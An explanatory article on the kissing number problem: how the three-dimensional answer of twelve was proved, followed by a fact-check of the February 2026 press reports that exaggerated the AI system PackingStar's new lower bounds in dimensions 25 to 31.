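László Fejes Tóth found a better estimate in 1943. He marked the points where the outer balls touch the central one and joined neighbouring points to divide the surface into triangles. N points give 2N − 4 triangles, and any two points are at least 60 degrees apart. If there is no room for another ball, one can choose the triangles so that each has at least the area of the triangle whose sides are all 60 degrees. On a ball of radius 1, that area is about 0.5513, and the area of the whole surface is 4π, or about 12.566.

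| Balls | Triangles | Smallest possible total area | Share of the surface |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 20 | 11.03 | 88% |
| 13 | 22 | 12.13 | 97% |
| 14 | 24 | 13.23 | 105% |

This rules out fourteen balls but not thirteen, which would leave about 3 percent of the surface to spare. Thirteen is impossible because 22 triangles of nearly the smallest size don't fit together around a ball.

Pfender and Ziegler call it "a close call". In the best arrangement of thirteen points on a sphere, the closest two are about 57.1 degrees apart, less than three degrees short of the required 60. If the central ball were 9.1 percent wider than the others, thirteen balls could touch it.

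### How to prove that they don't

Reinhold Hoppe published a proof in 1874, but it contained a mistake. Schütte and van der Waerden gave the first correct proof in 1953, and in 1956 John Leech sketched a shorter one that uses the same areas.

Suppose thirteen points are all at least 60 degrees apart, and a line joins every two that are less than about 81.8 degrees apart, the angle whose cosine is 1/7. These lines never cross, so they divide the surface into triangles, quadrilaterals and larger polygons. With this choice of angle, two lines that leave the same point are always more than 60 degrees apart, so at most five can meet there.

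Twenty-two triangles of the smallest size would leave about 0.438 of the surface area uncovered. A quadrilateral replaces two triangles and takes up at least 0.231 more area than they would. A pentagon replaces three and takes up at least 0.572 more. The surface therefore has room for at most one quadrilateral and no polygon with more sides.

That leaves two cases:

- If there are only triangles, the 22 triangles have 66 sides. Each line is a side of two triangles, so there are 33 lines with 66 ends. But thirteen points with at most five lines each have room for only 65 ends.
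- If there is one quadrilateral, there are 20 triangles and 64 ends. Twelve of the points must then have five lines each, and the other must have four. Anyone who tries to draw this network finds that it can't be completed.

So thirteen balls can't all touch the central one. In the first case, the contradiction depends on a single line end. Pfender and Ziegler warn that turning Leech's sketch into a complete proof is "a substantial challenge", partly because the minimum areas must also be proved.

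The linear-programming bound that settles dimensions 8 and 24 gives only 13 in three dimensions. As Pfender and Ziegler explain, proving 12 by this method would require a polynomial that is zero, or very close to it, at every cosine that occurs in an arrangement of twelve balls. But the twelve balls can roll on the central one, so these cosines cover a range of values. Musin later extended the method to prove 12, using basic calculus and simple geometry on the sphere.

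### The coverage in February 2026

The main Chinese article, by 王, appeared in Science and Technology Daily, and Huanqiu carried it on 15 February. Its headline translates roughly as "With AI's help, Chinese team conquers classic maths problem". The verb 攻克 ("conquers") usually implies overcoming or solving a difficult problem. In the text, however, 王 writes about broken records and gives the correct date for the three-dimensional proof.

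*Unveiling the Kissing Number Mystery Through AI Innovation*, on the careers site AcademicJobs, is more careful in its main claim. It describes the results as "new lower bounds" and correctly lists the six dimensions where the exact kissing number is known, but it gets several details wrong. Another English-language summary claimed that PackingStar had solved a problem posed by Newton and computed optimal packings above 24 dimensions.

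| Statement | Where | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| PackingStar set new lower bounds in dimensions 25 to 31 | AcademicJobs | Accurate | Its arrangements were larger than the earlier ones |
| The three-dimensional question was open until 1953 | 王, AcademicJobs | Accurate | Hoppe's earlier proof was faulty |
| Progress in so many dimensions at once is extremely rare | 王 | Loose | Groups had improved the same seven dimensions in 2011 and 2016 |
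| The field had made only seven substantial advances in 50 years | 王 | Loose | There were at least nine between 1979 and 2025, depending on what counts |
| PackingStar set a record in 13 dimensions | 王 | Wrong without a qualification | 1,146 is a record only for rational configurations |
| Progress had stalled above 24 dimensions | AcademicJobs | Wrong | The records there had risen in 2011 and 2016 |
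| The 240 spheres in eight dimensions are related to the Leech lattice | AcademicJobs | Wrong | They come from the E8 lattice |
| Rational structures have "integer cosines" | AcademicJobs | Wrong | The cosines are fractions, such as 1/4 and 1/2 |
| Proofs of the new bounds are still to come | AcademicJobs | Wrong | An explicit arrangement proves a lower bound |
| PackingStar solved Newton's problem | English summary | Wrong | The answer has been known since 1953 |
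| It computed optimal packings above 24 dimensions | English summary | Wrong | Nobody knows the maximum in any of those dimensions |
| The kissing number in 24 dimensions is 196,950 | English summary | Wrong | It is 196,560 |

The mistake about proofs is the most understandable, because nobody has proved that the arrangements are the largest possible.

### Where the wording came from

Ma and colleagues don't claim to have solved the kissing problem. In the preprint version current in February, they list the usual six solved dimensions and call their own results lower bounds. But they also use "kissing number" for the size of the best known arrangement. One of their tables presents "new kissing numbers" for dimensions 25 to 31, and they write that PackingStar reached "a kissing number of 1146" in 13 dimensions. Since a kissing number is by definition a maximum, a reporter could easily conclude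 that the team had found the maximum.

The claim that PackingStar computed optimal packings probably also comes from repeating guesses without their qualifications. Ma and colleagues wrote that their 25-dimensional configuration "may represent the optimal 25-dimensional arrangement", but added that a rigorous proof was lacking. They also suggested that their way of combining the Leech subsets was optimal, but only "within this construction pathway".

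The error about 13 dimensions did not come from the preprint, in which Ma and colleagues state that 1,146 does not exceed the record of 1,154. 王 lists 13 along with twelve other dimensions in which PackingStar broke records for "kissing numbers and generalized kissing numbers", but the 13-dimensional result is a record for neither. The wrong figure for 24 dimensions did not come from the team either, since the preprint has the right one.

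Some of the grander phrases in the coverage come from the team. Ma and colleagues call the kissing problem the local analogue of Hilbert's 18th problem, which includes sphere packing, and 王 repeats this almost word for word. AcademicJobs attributes the sentence "AI reshapes mathematical intuitions" to the team, and the preprint similarly describes AI's power to "reshape established mathematical intuitions".

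Reporters exaggerate human results on this problem in the same way. When Mikhail Ganzhinov raised the lower bounds in dimensions 10, 11 and 14, his institute, HIIT, announced "new 'kissing number' bounds". Popular Science reported this as a solution in its headline, *Human outsmarts Google DeepMind AI, solving centuries-old ‘kissing problem’*. So the exaggeration has little to do with AI or the Chinese press. "Solved" is shorter and more familiar than "lower bound", which needs explaining.

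### Is it fair to mention Newton?

It is fair to trace the problem to Newton, as mathematicians themselves do. The modern question differs from the 1694 question only in the number of dimensions. Ma and colleagues name Newton in the first sentence of their preprint, and Ganzhinov mentioned Newton's conversation with Gregory when he explained his work.

The kissing problem has a separate answer in each dimension, so an arrangement in 25 dimensions doesn't show how many balls can touch a central one in three. Newton's name also makes the wait for these results seem longer than it was. The seven records PackingStar broke dated from 2016, and nobody could have asked about lifting Leech vectors before Leech described the lattice in the 1960s.

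An accurate one-sentence report in February 2026 would have been: "Researchers in Beijing and Shanghai used an AI system to show that, in each dimension from 25 to 31, more equal spheres can touch a central one than anyone had shown before, but the maximum is still unknown."
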